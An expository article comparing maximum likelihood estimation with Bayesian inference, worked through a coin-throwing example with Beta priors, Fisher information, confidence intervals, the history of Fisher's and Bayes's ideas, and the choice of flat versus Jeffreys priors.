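# Maximum likelihood estimates and Bayesian posteriors: what each reports and when they differ

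## What does each method report?

Maximum likelihood estimation and Bayesian inference are two ways to learn about an unknown quantity, such as a drug's cure rate, from data that depend partly on chance. Maximum likelihood estimation reports the single value that makes the observed data most probable. Bayesian inference reports a probability distribution over all the values the quantity could have. To get it, the analyst starts with a distribution that describes what was known or believed before seeing the data, then updates it using Bayes' theorem. Both methods use the same model of how the data arise, and they usually lead to similar conclusions when data are plentiful. They can differ a good deal when there are few data or many unknown quantities. Statisticians have argued for more than a century about whether an unknown but fixed quantity can have a probability distribution at all.

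The Bayesian method is older. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Thomas Bayes considered an event of unknown probability that has happened and failed known numbers of times, and worked out the chance that its probability lies between any two given values. His friend Richard Price sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. Edwards (1997) notes in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* that the British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced maximum likelihood in 1912 but did not give it that name until 1922. Fisher's 1922 paper, *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, addressed Bayes's problem but gave a different kind of answer. It also introduced much of the vocabulary that both sides now use. According to Stigler's *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician*, the paper was the first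 to use "parameter" in its modern statistical sense, and Bayesians of the later twentieth century adopted Fisher's framework, though they used it differently.

### The coin and its likelihood

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 throws, and its chance of heads, θ (theta), is unknown. Drawing a conclusion about θ from the throws requires a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of an unknown number called the parameter. Here the parameter is θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the model assumes that every throw has the same chance θ of landing heads and that no throw affects another. Setting θ to 0.5 gives the distribution for a fair coin, and setting it to 0.9 gives the distribution for a coin heavily biased towards heads.

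Under this model, any particular order of 7 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, because each head contributes a factor θ and each tail a factor 1 − θ. There are 120 such orders, so

P(7 heads in 10 throws, given θ) = 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³.

For a fixed θ, this formula gives a probability distribution over the number of heads, from 0 to 10, and the eleven probabilities add up to 1. If the data are instead fixed at 7 heads and θ varies, the formula gives the likelihood, a curve showing the probability of the observed result under each candidate value of θ. The probability of exactly 7 heads in 10 throws is 0.117 for a fair coin, 0.267 for a coin with θ = 0.7, and 0.057 for one with θ = 0.9.

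The likelihood consists of probabilities, but it is not a probability distribution over θ. The area under its curve from θ = 0 to θ = 1 need not be 1, and here it is 1/11. Its values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. The likelihood of 0.7 is about 2.28 times that of 0.5, which means that coins with a 0.7 chance of heads would produce this result about 2.28 times as often as fair coins would. Fisher chose the new word "likelihood" to mark this distinction, and defined it only up to a constant multiplier, such as the factor 120 here. *Probabilistic Models*, Grosse's lecture notes that work a coin example through both methods, omits this factor, which leaves every comparison between values of θ unchanged.

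### The maximum likelihood estimate

The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value at which the likelihood is highest. Logarithms make it easy to find, since the logarithm of a curve peaks at the same place as the curve itself. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is

7 log θ + 3 log(1 − θ),

and its slope at any θ is 7/θ − 3/(1 − θ). The slope is zero when 7(1 − θ) = 3θ, that is, when θ = 0.7. At the two ends of the range the likelihood is zero, because a coin that never lands heads, or always does, could not have produced these throws. So 0.7 is the maximum. The same steps with any other counts give the number of heads divided by the number of throws.

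The value 0.7 is a point estimate, a single value that one reports for an unknown quantity. It is the value of θ that makes the data most probable, which need not be the most probable value of θ given the data, though people often take it for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) makes this distinction for a similar example. The 0.267 above is a probability of throws, and the calculation can't give a probability for a value of θ without a further assumption.

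Users of maximum likelihood normally report a standard error alongside the estimate of 0.7. The standard error, here about 0.145, measures how much the estimate would vary across repeated sets of ten throws of the same coin. Fisher called a formula for a statistic's probable error, an older measure of the same kind, "a practical necessity". Both methods therefore report uncertainty, but the Bayesian report describes a spread of values of θ, given the one set of throws that took place.

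### Bayes' theorem

A Bayesian analysis needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution over the values of θ before the data are taken into account. This is the prior. The distribution over the same values after the data is the posterior, and Bayes' theorem connects the two. The theorem follows from writing one probability in two ways. The probability that θ has a certain value and that these data occur is the prior probability of the value times the probability of the data given the value. It is also the probability of the data times the probability of the value given the data. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the probability of the data gives

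P(θ given data) = P(θ) × P(data given θ) / P(data).

The left side is the posterior. The right side is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all values of θ. The divisor serves only to make the posterior add up to 1. Because it is the same for every θ, people usually shorten the formula to "the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood."

The arithmetic is easier to see in a simplified version of the coin example, where θ can take only five values, each with a prior probability of 0.2.

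| θ | Prior | Likelihood of 7 heads in 10 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0090 | 0.0018 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1172 | 0.0234 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2668 | 0.0534 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0574 | 0.0115 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1 | 0.4504 | 0.0901 | 1 |

Each posterior entry is the number to its left divided by 0.0901. The likelihood is highest at 0.7, so maximum likelihood reports only that value. The posterior probability is also highest at 0.7, but the probability that the coin is fair is about one in four.

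### The Beta distribution

In the full problem θ can be any number between 0 and 1, so no single value has a positive probability of its own. Probability attaches to ranges instead, and the prior and posterior become densities, curves for which the area above a range is the probability of that range. The simplest prior is flat: it gives every value of θ the same density, here 1. Whether a flat prior deserves any special standing is a question that needs an argument of its own, but it makes the arithmetic easy. Prior times likelihood is just the likelihood curve, 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³. Its area is 1/11, so multiplying by 11 brings the total to 1, and the posterior density is

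1320 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³.

Bayes obtained the same curve from a physical arrangement, a level square table on which a thrown ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws one ball and draws a line through its resting place, parallel to one side of the table. They then throw a second ball repeatedly, noting only whether it stops between the line and that side. The line's position determines the chance of this, and because the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere, every value of that chance was equally probable at the outset. An observer who cannot see the line but learns that the second ball stopped between it and the chosen side 7 times in 10 has the same inference problem as someone with the coin and a flat prior. The flat prior for the table follows from how the line was placed, whereas for an ordinary coin it is an assumption.

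The curve belongs to a standard family, the Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two positive numbers, a and b, and a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Its mean is a/(a + b). The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), since both exponents are then zero. The family suits coins because the likelihood has the same form, a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. A prior Beta(a, b) together with h heads and t tails therefore gives the posterior

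Beta(a + h, b + t).

Finding the posterior now only requires adding counts. One can think of a and b as heads and tails counted before the first throw, which is why Grosse calls them pseudo-counts. The flat prior has one of each, so adding 7 heads and 3 tails gives Beta(8, 4). An analyst who felt fairly sure that the coin was close to fair would use larger pseudo-counts, such as 20 of each, and would get Beta(27, 23) with the same data.

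The mean of the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the average value of θ, is 8/12, or 0.667. It is slightly below 0.7 because the prior's extra head and extra tail pull it towards one half. The posterior mode, where the curve peaks, is 0.7, which is also the peak of the likelihood because the prior is flat. The mode is also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The mean and the mode are both point estimates, so a Bayesian can report a single number too. The posterior's standard deviation, its typical spread around the mean, is 0.13.

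The same curve also gives ranges for θ. Cutting off 2.5% of the area at each end leaves the range from about 0.39 to 0.89, called a 95% credible interval. Given the model and the prior, the probability that θ lies in this range is 0.95. The area to the right of one half is 0.887, which is the probability that the coin favours heads. Bayes gave a formula for such areas as a difference between two series of powers, and for 7 successes and 3 failures it also gives 0.887. Fisher, by contrast, denied in 1922 that a sample alone can tell us anything about the probability that the parameter lies between two named values. The disagreement is over whether a fixed θ can have a probability.

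### Seventy heads in a hundred

If the coin instead lands heads 70 times in 100 throws, the share of heads is the same, so the maximum likelihood estimate is still 0.7. The flat prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail, so the posterior is Beta(71, 31).

| | 7 heads in 10 | 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood estimate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.145 | 0.046 |
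| Posterior from a flat prior | Beta(8, 4) | Beta(71, 31) |
| Posterior mean | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.131 | 0.045 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| Probability that θ is above 0.5 | 0.887 | over 0.9999 |

The maximum likelihood estimate stays the same after the extra ninety throws, but its standard error shrinks. The posterior standard deviation also shrinks, from 0.13 to 0.045, close to the standard error. The posterior mean moves up towards 0.7 because the prior's two extra counts matter less among a hundred throws than among ten.

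The likelihood curve also narrows with the extra throws. After ten throws the likelihood of 0.7 was 2.28 times that of 0.5. After a hundred it is roughly 3,700 times as large, because every further ten throws with the same share of heads multiplies the ratio by 2.28. The estimate alone gives the location of the curve's peak but not its width. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, shows the same narrowing with the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. In one sample 6 of 13 films passed, and in another 46 of 99, both about 46%. The smaller sample is reasonably compatible with any pass rate between 15% and 75%, while the larger one makes rates outside 35% to 55% implausible.

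### Updating in steps

Bayes' theorem can be applied as the throws come in. Suppose the first five throws give 4 heads and 1 tail. The flat prior Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.714. This posterior serves as the prior for the next five throws, which give 3 heads and 2 tails. The result is Beta(8, 4), the same distribution that came from all ten throws at once. If the two batches came in the other order, the posterior would be Beta(4, 3) after five throws, with a mean of 0.571, and still Beta(8, 4) after ten. Updating after every throw also gives Beta(8, 4), because each batch multiplies the curve by a factor and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

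The posterior can change a lot as data come in. The textbook chapter uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 26 of 40 people delivered what they took to be a severe electric shock to another person. Its imaginary psychologist expects few people to obey, so the prior is Beta(1, 10). The chapter spreads the 40 participants over three invented days, with 1 of 10 obeying on the first, 17 of 20 on the second and 8 of 10 on the third. The psychologist's posterior mean is 0.10 after the first day, 0.46 after the second and 0.53 after the third. With the days reversed, it goes from 0.43 to 0.63 to 0.53, and the final posterior is Beta(27, 24) in either order.

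A point estimate alone cannot be carried forward in this way. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0.8 after the first batch of coin throws and 0.6 for the second batch alone. Their average is the right answer for all ten throws only because the batches are the same size. Without the number of throws behind it, the 0.8 could not be combined with later results. The whole likelihood curve can be carried forward, by multiplying it by the curve for the next batch and finding the new peak, so stepwise learning is not unique to the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method also gives a probability distribution for θ at every stage.

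The multiplication requires the throws to be independent of one another once θ is fixed. The proof in *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* also assumes that the data are independent when θ is unknown, which is unnecessary and false for this coin. Under the flat prior, each throw has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability that both land heads is 1/3 rather than 1/4, because a head on the first throw is some evidence that the coin favours heads. The correct divisor in the second step is the probability of the new data given the old. That divisor does not depend on θ, so the final posterior is the same.

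## Why pick the value that makes the data most probable?

If a coin lands heads seven times in ten throws, a probability of heads of 0.7 makes that result more probable than any other value would, but that alone is not much reason to believe the estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and who names the order correctly for five cups. If students who guess are right half the time and students with a real talent are right three quarters of the time, five correct answers have a probability of 0.031 for a guesser and 0.237 for a talented student. Talent makes the result more than seven times as probable, so it is the maximum likelihood answer. But if only one student in a hundred has the talent, then among 10,000 students about 24 talented ones and 309 guessers will get all five cups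 right, so a student with a perfect score is probably a guesser.

Maximum likelihood leaves out how common the talent is, which is often unknown. It therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the probability that its answer is correct, and finding one took more than 150 years.

### From "most probable" to "maximum likelihood"

The idea grew out of astronomy and surveying, where repeated measurements of the same star or landmark disagree and someone has to choose one value. Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, traces it to the eighteenth century. In 1760, Johann Heinrich Lambert worked out only the case of two measurements, and wrongly held that their average is always the most probable value. If errors follow the Cauchy curve, which is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has much heavier tails, two measurements that lie far apart give a likelihood with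 a peak near each of them and a dip at the average. Daniel Bernoulli came closer to the modern method in 1778. He assumed a curve for the errors, multiplied together its heights at all the measurements, and took as the true position the value that made the product largest.

This is maximum likelihood without the name, but Bernoulli had no real argument for it, and Stigler finds none in any of the early attempts. Early writers called the result "most probable" because it maximised the only probability they had, that of the data.

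In 1809, Carl Friedrich Gauss gave a reason for this choice. He assumed a flat prior, under which the posterior peaks where the likelihood does. If the errors are normal, the peak is also the value with the smallest sum of squared errors, because the logarithm of a normal curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre. This method, least squares, was easy to use, and it appeared in nineteenth-century textbooks, often without the flat prior that Gauss had needed to justify it.

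Fisher learned it from such textbooks. In his first paper, written in 1912 when he was a Cambridge undergraduate, he complained that the usual ways of fitting a curve to data were arbitrary. The least squares answer changes if one re-expresses the measurements on another scale. The method of moments matches the model's average, average square and so on to those of the data, and its answer depends on which of these one matches. Fisher instead proposed an "absolute criterion", which was to choose the parameter values that make the observations most probable. *Three Early Papers on Efficient Parametric Estimation* (Edwards, 1997) reprints the paper with a commentary.

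Aldrich (1997), in *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*, shows that Fisher justified this criterion simply by asserting that the probability of a set of parameter values is proportional to the probability those values give to the data. He called this "inverse probability", an old name for reasoning from data back to causes. Most of his contemporaries used the term to mean Bayes' theorem with a flat prior. Fisher instead allowed comparing one parameter value with another but ruled out adding up the curve over a range of values, because the total would depend on the scale chosen for the parameter.

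Two criticisms forced Fisher to be clearer. In 1916 Kirstine Smith, a student in Karl Pearson's laboratory in London, objected that with continuous measurements the method maximises a density, not a probability, because any exact set of measurements has an infinitely small probability. Pearson agreed with her. He declined to publish a note in which Fisher attacked Smith's method, but invited Fisher to write a defence of his own. Stigler, in *Fisher in 1921*, argues that this challenge contributed considerably to Fisher's great paper of 1922, though Fisher never acknowledged it. In 1917 Pearson and his co-workers dismissed Fisher's estimate of a correlation because they took it to rest on a flat prior. Aldrich reports that this made Fisher angry. Fisher replied in 1921 by defining likelihood as a quantity separate from probability.

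In 1922 Fisher wrote that he must "plead guilty" to having based his original argument on inverse probability. He now rejected that principle along with the flat prior, which is flat on one scale only. He still recommended mostly the same estimates, but now justified them by how they behave in repeated samples. According to *The Revolutionary Paper, 1922* (2007), nobody had previously formulated a general theory of inference about parameters on this frequency basis.

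### Why the estimate settles on the true value

An estimate ought at least to approach the true value as the data accumulate. Statisticians call an estimate that does so consistent. For a coin that lands heads h times and tails t times in n throws, the log-likelihood peaks at h/n. Dividing it by n leaves the peak where it is and gives the average contribution of a throw, apart from a constant:

(h/n) log θ + (t/n) log(1 − θ).

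Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6. As the number of throws grows, h/n approaches 0.6 and t/n approaches 0.4, so the curve approaches 0.6 log θ + 0.4 log(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to much more than coins. Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities of independent observations into a sum, and as the number of observations grows, the average of the terms approaches its expected value. That expected value is highest at the parameter value that generated the data, because no distribution gives the observations a higher expected log-probability than the one they came from.

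For this conclusion to hold, the true distribution has to belong to the model, and different parameter values have to give different distributions. The number of parameters must not keep growing with the data, since Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that the estimate can otherwise settle on a wrong value. The curve also has to get close to its limit at all parameter values at once, so that no peak remains far from the true value. This last condition is the hard part of a proof, and Stigler explains that the American statistician Harold Hotelling overlooked the difficulty in the one he published in 1930.

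### Curvature and the standard error

The standard error of 0.145 for the coin also comes from the log-likelihood, and depends on how sharply the curve peaks. The standard error is small when the curve drops steeply on both sides, because values slightly away from the peak then make the data much less probable. It is larger when the top is nearly flat, because many values then make the data almost equally probable.

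The second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, measures this sharpness. For 7 heads and 3 tails it is

−7/θ² − 3/(1 − θ)²,

which at θ = 0.7 comes to −14.3 − 33.3 = −47.6. Near its peak a smooth curve is close to a parabola, so the log-likelihood falls by about ½ × 47.6 × (θ − 0.7)² as θ moves away from 0.7. The logarithm of a normal curve with standard deviation s falls by ½ × (θ − 0.7)²/s². The two match if s² = 1/47.6 = 0.021, which makes s equal to 0.145. For 70 heads in 100 throws the curvature is ten times as great, so the standard error is smaller by a factor of the square root of ten.

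Fisher showed that, in large samples, this s is the standard deviation of the maximum likelihood estimate over repeated samples. For a coin tossed n times, s is the square root of θ(1 − θ)/n, with the estimate in place of the unknown θ. Fisher called this the "well-known formula", and his method gives corresponding formulas for models where they would be hard to guess.

The expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value, with its sign reversed, is called the Fisher information. For n throws of a coin with probability θ of heads, it is n/(θ(1 − θ)). Each throw contributes 4 if the coin is fair and about 11 if θ = 0.9, because the share of heads varies less from sample to sample when nearly every throw lands heads. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, Fisher (1935) defended the word "information" by checking it against common sense. Information from independent observations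 adds up, observations whose probabilities do not depend on the parameter contribute none, and no processing of the data can increase the total.

### The smallest possible spread

Fisher's main claim for maximum likelihood was that, in large samples, no other reasonable estimate varies less around the truth. In one of his 1922 examples, someone draws lines at random through a point one unit away from a long straight line and records where they cross it. The crossings follow a Cauchy distribution, and the problem is to find its centre. The mean of 100 crossings is no more accurate than a single crossing. With 100 crossings, the median has a standard error of about 0.157, and the maximum likelihood estimate has one of about 0.141. The median would need about 123 crossings to be as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate is with 100.

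The proof that no other estimate can do much better uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value. Across samples, this slope has an average of zero and a variance equal to the Fisher information. Suppose an estimate is normally distributed around the true value with variance V, and we group all possible samples by the value the estimate takes. The variance of the slope is then the sum of a part between groups, which is 1/V, and a part within groups, which cannot be negative. So 1/V is at most the information, which means V is at least 1 divided by the information. Fisher then showed that the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches this limit as the sample grows. For the coin, the variance of h/n is exactly θ(1 − θ)/n, which equals the limit at every sample size.

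Fisher at first believed something stronger. In an abstract published in November 1921, he stated that maximum likelihood always yields a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the sample's information about the parameter. For coin tosses, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, since the order of the tosses adds no information about the probability of heads. Fisher left the claim out of his 1922 paper and asked readers to form their own opinion. By 1925 he knew that some models have no sufficient statistic with as few dimensions as the parameter.

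"Reasonable" also needed a definition. In 1951 Joseph Hodges, a statistician at Berkeley, constructed an estimate that is more accurate than maximum likelihood at one parameter value. Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 from 10,000 observations, so that the sample mean has a standard error of 0.01. Hodges's rule uses the sample mean unless it lies within 0.1 of zero, and then shrinks it, say by half. If the true mean is zero, this halves the error. But if the true mean is 0.1, the rule reports about 0.05 half of the time, which is five standard errors too low. Lucien Le Cam then proved that such gains are possible only on a set of parameter values with total length zero. Modern theorems exclude estimates like Hodges's by requiring that an estimate behave in nearly the same way at neighbouring parameter values.

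The log-likelihood must also be smooth, the set of possible observations must not depend on the parameter, and the parameter's true value must not lie at the edge of its range. A coin with two heads violates the last condition, because its probability of heads is 1. It gives an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0, as does any other coin that happens to land heads every time. The guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows without bound. Fisher spoke of the "complete unreality" of the subject matter of large-sample theory.

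### Changing the scale

The maximum likelihood estimate does not depend on how the parameter is expressed, whatever the sample size. For example, a coin can be described by its odds, θ/(1 − θ), instead of by θ. If θ = 0.7 makes the data most probable, then so do odds of 7 to 3, because describing a coin differently does not change the probability of the throws. Fisher had noticed this property by 1912, and it is why he thought his criterion "absolute".

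Some other desirable properties, such as unbiasedness, are lost when the scale changes. An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. The share of heads is an unbiased estimate of θ, but its square is a biased estimate of θ². If θ is 0.7, the square of the share of heads in ten throws averages 0.511, while θ² is 0.49. Fisher concluded that unbiasedness was not worth insisting on, because anyone who estimates a quantity also estimates its square and its reciprocal, and removing the bias from one usually introduces bias into the others. Bias can still matter. When the mean and variance of a normal distribution are both unknown, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is too small on average. With only two observations, it averages half the true value.

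### What a confidence interval means

A normal distribution has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so going 1.96 × 0.145 either side of 0.7 gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the coin, from 0.42 to 0.98.

The 95% is how often the procedure should produce an interval that contains the true θ. If many people each threw the same coin ten times and calculated an interval in this way, θ would stay fixed, the intervals would differ, and about 95% of them should contain θ. Any particular interval, such as 0.42 to 0.98, either contains θ or does not, and the procedure gives no probability that it does.

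For ten throws, even the 95% is too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the calculation uses the estimate in place of the unknown true value, which can make the interval the wrong width. One can find the actual percentage by listing all eleven possible results and adding up the probabilities of those whose interval contains the true value.

| True chance of heads | Share of intervals from ten throws that contain it |
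|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 65% |

The last figure is so low mainly because a coin with θ = 0.9 lands heads on all ten throws in 35% of samples, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 1. With a hundred throws and a true chance of 0.7, the share is very close to 95%.

The parabola is also a poor fit to the likelihood of ten throws. If it were exact, the likelihood at each end of the interval would be about 15% of its peak. It is actually about 20% at 0.42 and well under 1% at 0.98, so the interval stretches too far upwards. One remedy is to use the two points where the likelihood has fallen to 15% of its peak as the limits, which gives 0.39 to 0.92. Like the estimate, these limits can be converted to the odds or any other scale and match what the method gives on that scale. The limits from the 1.96 rule depend on the scale used. Applied to the logarithm of the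 odds and converted back, the rule gives 0.38 to 0.90 instead of 0.42 to 0.98.

### A likelihood with no maximum

The likelihood has a highest point in all these examples, but for some ordinary models it has none, and collecting more data does not change this.

Suppose a set of measurements mixes two groups, such as the heights of men and women with the labels missing. In a natural model, each measurement comes from one of two normal distributions. The five parameters are the two means, the two standard deviations and the share of the first group. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each measurement, and each factor is a weighted sum of the two normal densities at that measurement.

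If we centre the first curve exactly on one of the measurements and keep narrowing it, its height there grows without limit, because its total area has to stay 1. The second curve stays wide and keeps the other factors from shrinking towards zero, so the whole product also grows without limit. For example, the best single normal distribution for the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. We can use that as the second group, centre the first group on 3, and give each group a share of one half. With a standard deviation of 0.001 for the first group, the likelihood is 44 times that of the best single normal. With 0.00001, it is about 4,400 times as high. The likelihood keeps rising as the first group narrows, even though no one would believe that half of the population lies so close to 3.

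A single normal distribution does not have this problem, because as it narrows around one measurement, the density it gives the others falls towards zero faster than its peak rises. In a mixture, the wide component keeps the density at the other measurements above zero while the narrow component's peak rises without limit. With a thousand measurements, this can happen at each of the thousand points.

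Stigler reports that statisticians knew the normal mixture example in the 1950s, and that Le Cam discussed it in a 1990 review of cases where maximum likelihood fails. Le Cam thought it was probably due to Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. The review also covers an example by Raghu Raj Bahadur in which the likelihood does have a maximum, but the estimate goes to infinity as the data accumulate, whatever the true value. Bahadur's model is artificial. The normal mixture is the least contrived of the 1950s examples, though David Cox considered it somewhat pathological.

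In practice, people deal with the mixture's spikes in one of two ways. They can ignore the spikes and look for a local maximum, a peak that is higher than its surroundings though not the highest value overall. With enough data, one such peak normally lies near the true values, but there may be several, and the analyst has to choose among them. Or they can restrict the parameters, for instance by requiring the two groups to have the same standard deviation or by setting a lower limit on both standard deviations. Requiring the same standard deviation removes the spikes as long as there are at least three different measurements, but the assumption that the groups share one may be false.

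Smith's 1916 objection suggests another fix. The spikes can be infinitely high only because the likelihood uses densities. Real measurements are rounded, so a recorded height of 172 centimetres means something between 171.5 and 172.5, and the probability of that range can't exceed 1. A likelihood made from such probabilities can't be infinite. If the rounding is very fine, though, the likelihood may still be highest at a spike on a single measurement.

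## Is maximum likelihood the same as Bayesian inference with a flat prior?

With a flat prior, the posterior peaks where the likelihood does, so people often describe maximum likelihood as Bayesian inference with a flat prior. Pearson and his co-workers read Fisher's estimate of a correlation this way in 1917. According to *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022), they objected that a flat prior for a correlation goes against common experience, and they discussed several alternatives. Fisher replied in 1921 that "No assumption as to a priori probability is involved" (quoted in Aldrich's *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, 2008).

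With a flat prior, the posterior mode equals the maximum likelihood estimate, as long as the mode is found on the scale on which the prior is flat. The two methods can differ on other scales and in everything else a posterior contains.

### A prior that is flat on one scale only

Many statistical models for proportions use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which is 0 for a fair coin and has no upper or lower limit. A prior that is flat in θ, the chance of heads, peaks at log-odds of 0 and falls off on both sides. It gives a probability of 0.23 to log-odds between 0 and 1 (chances between 0.50 and 0.73), 0.07 to log-odds between 2 and 3 (chances between 0.88 and 0.95), and only 0.01 to log-odds between 4 and 5.

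The posterior changes shape in the same way. A short interval on the log-odds scale corresponds to one θ(1 − θ) times as long on the chance scale, so the density on the log-odds scale is the density on the chance scale multiplied by θ(1 − θ). After 7 heads in 10 throws, the posterior density on the chance scale is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. On the log-odds scale it is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)⁴, which peaks at θ = 8/12, or about 0.667. The maximum likelihood estimate corresponds to θ = 0.7 on both scales.

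The posterior is the same distribution on every scale, and it gives a probability of 0.887 that the coin favours heads. The peak of its density moves because the height of a density depends on how the scale is stretched.

An analyst who works in log-odds could instead start with a prior that is flat on that scale. As a density over the chance θ, this prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the posterior becomes Beta(7, 3). The posterior density over log-odds peaks at the value corresponding to θ = 0.7, but the density over θ peaks at 0.75. The prior is improper, meaning that the total area under it is infinite, because log-odds have no limits. The posterior is proper only if the data include at least one head and one tail, so ten heads in a row would not give a valid posterior.

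### Fisher's objection

Fisher made this argument in 1922 with an angle whose sine is 2θ − 1. The angle describes the coin as well as θ does, and maximum likelihood gives equivalent estimates whichever is used. But a flat prior on the angle gives a different posterior from a flat prior on θ, and Fisher thought ignorance gave no reason to prefer either prior. He called the flat prior "extremely arbitrary" and found it odd that assuming complete ignorance should yield exact knowledge of how θ is distributed.

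He added a version that doesn't involve scales. Suppose an observed result is equally probable under two conditions, X and Y, and we give them equal prior probabilities. If we then split X into two cases by an irrelevant distinction and give all three possibilities equal prior probabilities, X becomes twice as probable as Y, although we have learned nothing.

The German physiologist Johannes von Kries had raised the problem of scales earlier, using specific weight (the weight of a given volume of a substance) and specific volume (the volume of a given weight). Suppose we know only that a litre of some liquid weighs between 1 and 2 kilograms. If the prior is flat in the weight of a litre, the probability that a litre weighs less than 1.5 kilograms is 1/2. If the prior is flat in the volume of a kilogram, which lies between half a litre and a litre, the same probability is 2/3.

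Fisher concluded that the resemblance between maximum likelihood and the posterior mode was "quite superficial", because a suitable change of the parameter's scale can put the mode anywhere. For example, a scale that compresses the values around 0.4 into a very short interval can put the mode near 0.4. The probability of that region is unchanged but is spread over a shorter interval, so the density there rises above the density everywhere else.

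This objection applies to priors that people choose because they are flat, but not to priors that describe a known mechanism, such as Bayes's table, or summarise earlier studies. Those priors keep the same content when they are converted from one scale to another.

In a note to his essay, Bayes argued for the flat prior when nothing is known about an event, and Aldrich reports that Edwards and Stigler think this argument answers Fisher's objection. Under a flat prior for θ, each of the eleven possible results of ten throws, from no heads to ten, has probability 1/11. Bayes took this equality to express the absence of knowledge. The number of heads does not depend on how anyone describes the coin, and only the prior that is flat in θ makes all results equally probable for every number of throws. The argument therefore singles out θ as the scale on which the prior should be flat. But it assumes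 that ignorance makes all results equally probable. Someone about to test ten times whether an unfamiliar compound dissolves in water would expect ten successes or none, and would be surprised by five.

### Jeffreys's rule

In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946), Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that does not depend on the scale used for the parameter. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

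The rule works because the square root of the information changes with scale in the same way as a density. If one unit on a new scale covers k units on the old one, a density is multiplied by k and the information by k², so the square root of the information is also multiplied by k. An analyst who applies the rule to the chance of heads will therefore arrive at the same distribution as one who applies it to the log-odds.

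For n throws of a coin, the Fisher information is n/(θ(1 − θ)), so the prior density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). This is Beta(½, ½), which is lowest at θ = ½ and rises as θ approaches 0 or 1. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the posterior is Beta(7.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.682.

The Jeffreys prior is flat on the scale of the angle that Fisher used to argue against flat priors. On this scale the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is about 1/√n for every coin, so two coins a given distance apart are about equally easy to tell apart wherever they lie. Notes from Duke University describe the Jeffreys prior as uniform in this sense, under a different geometry from the usual one.

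| Prior flat in | Posterior after 7 heads in 10 | Peak on the chance scale | Peak on the log-odds scale, as a chance | Posterior mean of θ | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | Beta(8, 4) | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.887 |
| Fisher's angle (Jeffreys prior) | Beta(7.5, 3.5) | 0.722 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.898 |
| Log-odds | Beta(7, 3) | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.910 |

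The probability in the last column varies little. Each row down removes half a head and half a tail from the posterior's counts, and Jeffreys remarked that an ordinary change of prior matters about as much as one extra observation. The peaks vary more. Jeffreys's rule gives the same posterior distribution whichever scale it is applied to, but the peak is still at 0.722 on the chance scale, 0.682 on the log-odds scale and 0.7 on the angle scale.

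Under this rule, the posterior can depend on how the experiment was planned, which the maximum likelihood estimate here does not. Suppose that someone had planned to throw the coin until the third tail appeared, and this took ten throws. The likelihood has the same shape as before, so the maximum likelihood estimate is still 0.7. But the Fisher information is an average over all the results that the experiment could have produced, and those are now different. The information becomes 3/(θ(1 − θ)²), the posterior becomes Beta(7.5, 3), and its mean rises from 0.682 to 0.714. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley regarded this as an error. In a comment on Jeffreys's work, Lindley (2009) argues that a coin's chance of heads is a real property, and that ignorance of it should not depend on how someone plans to study it. *Rejoinder* (2009), the reply to that comment, agrees that the point is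 crucial.

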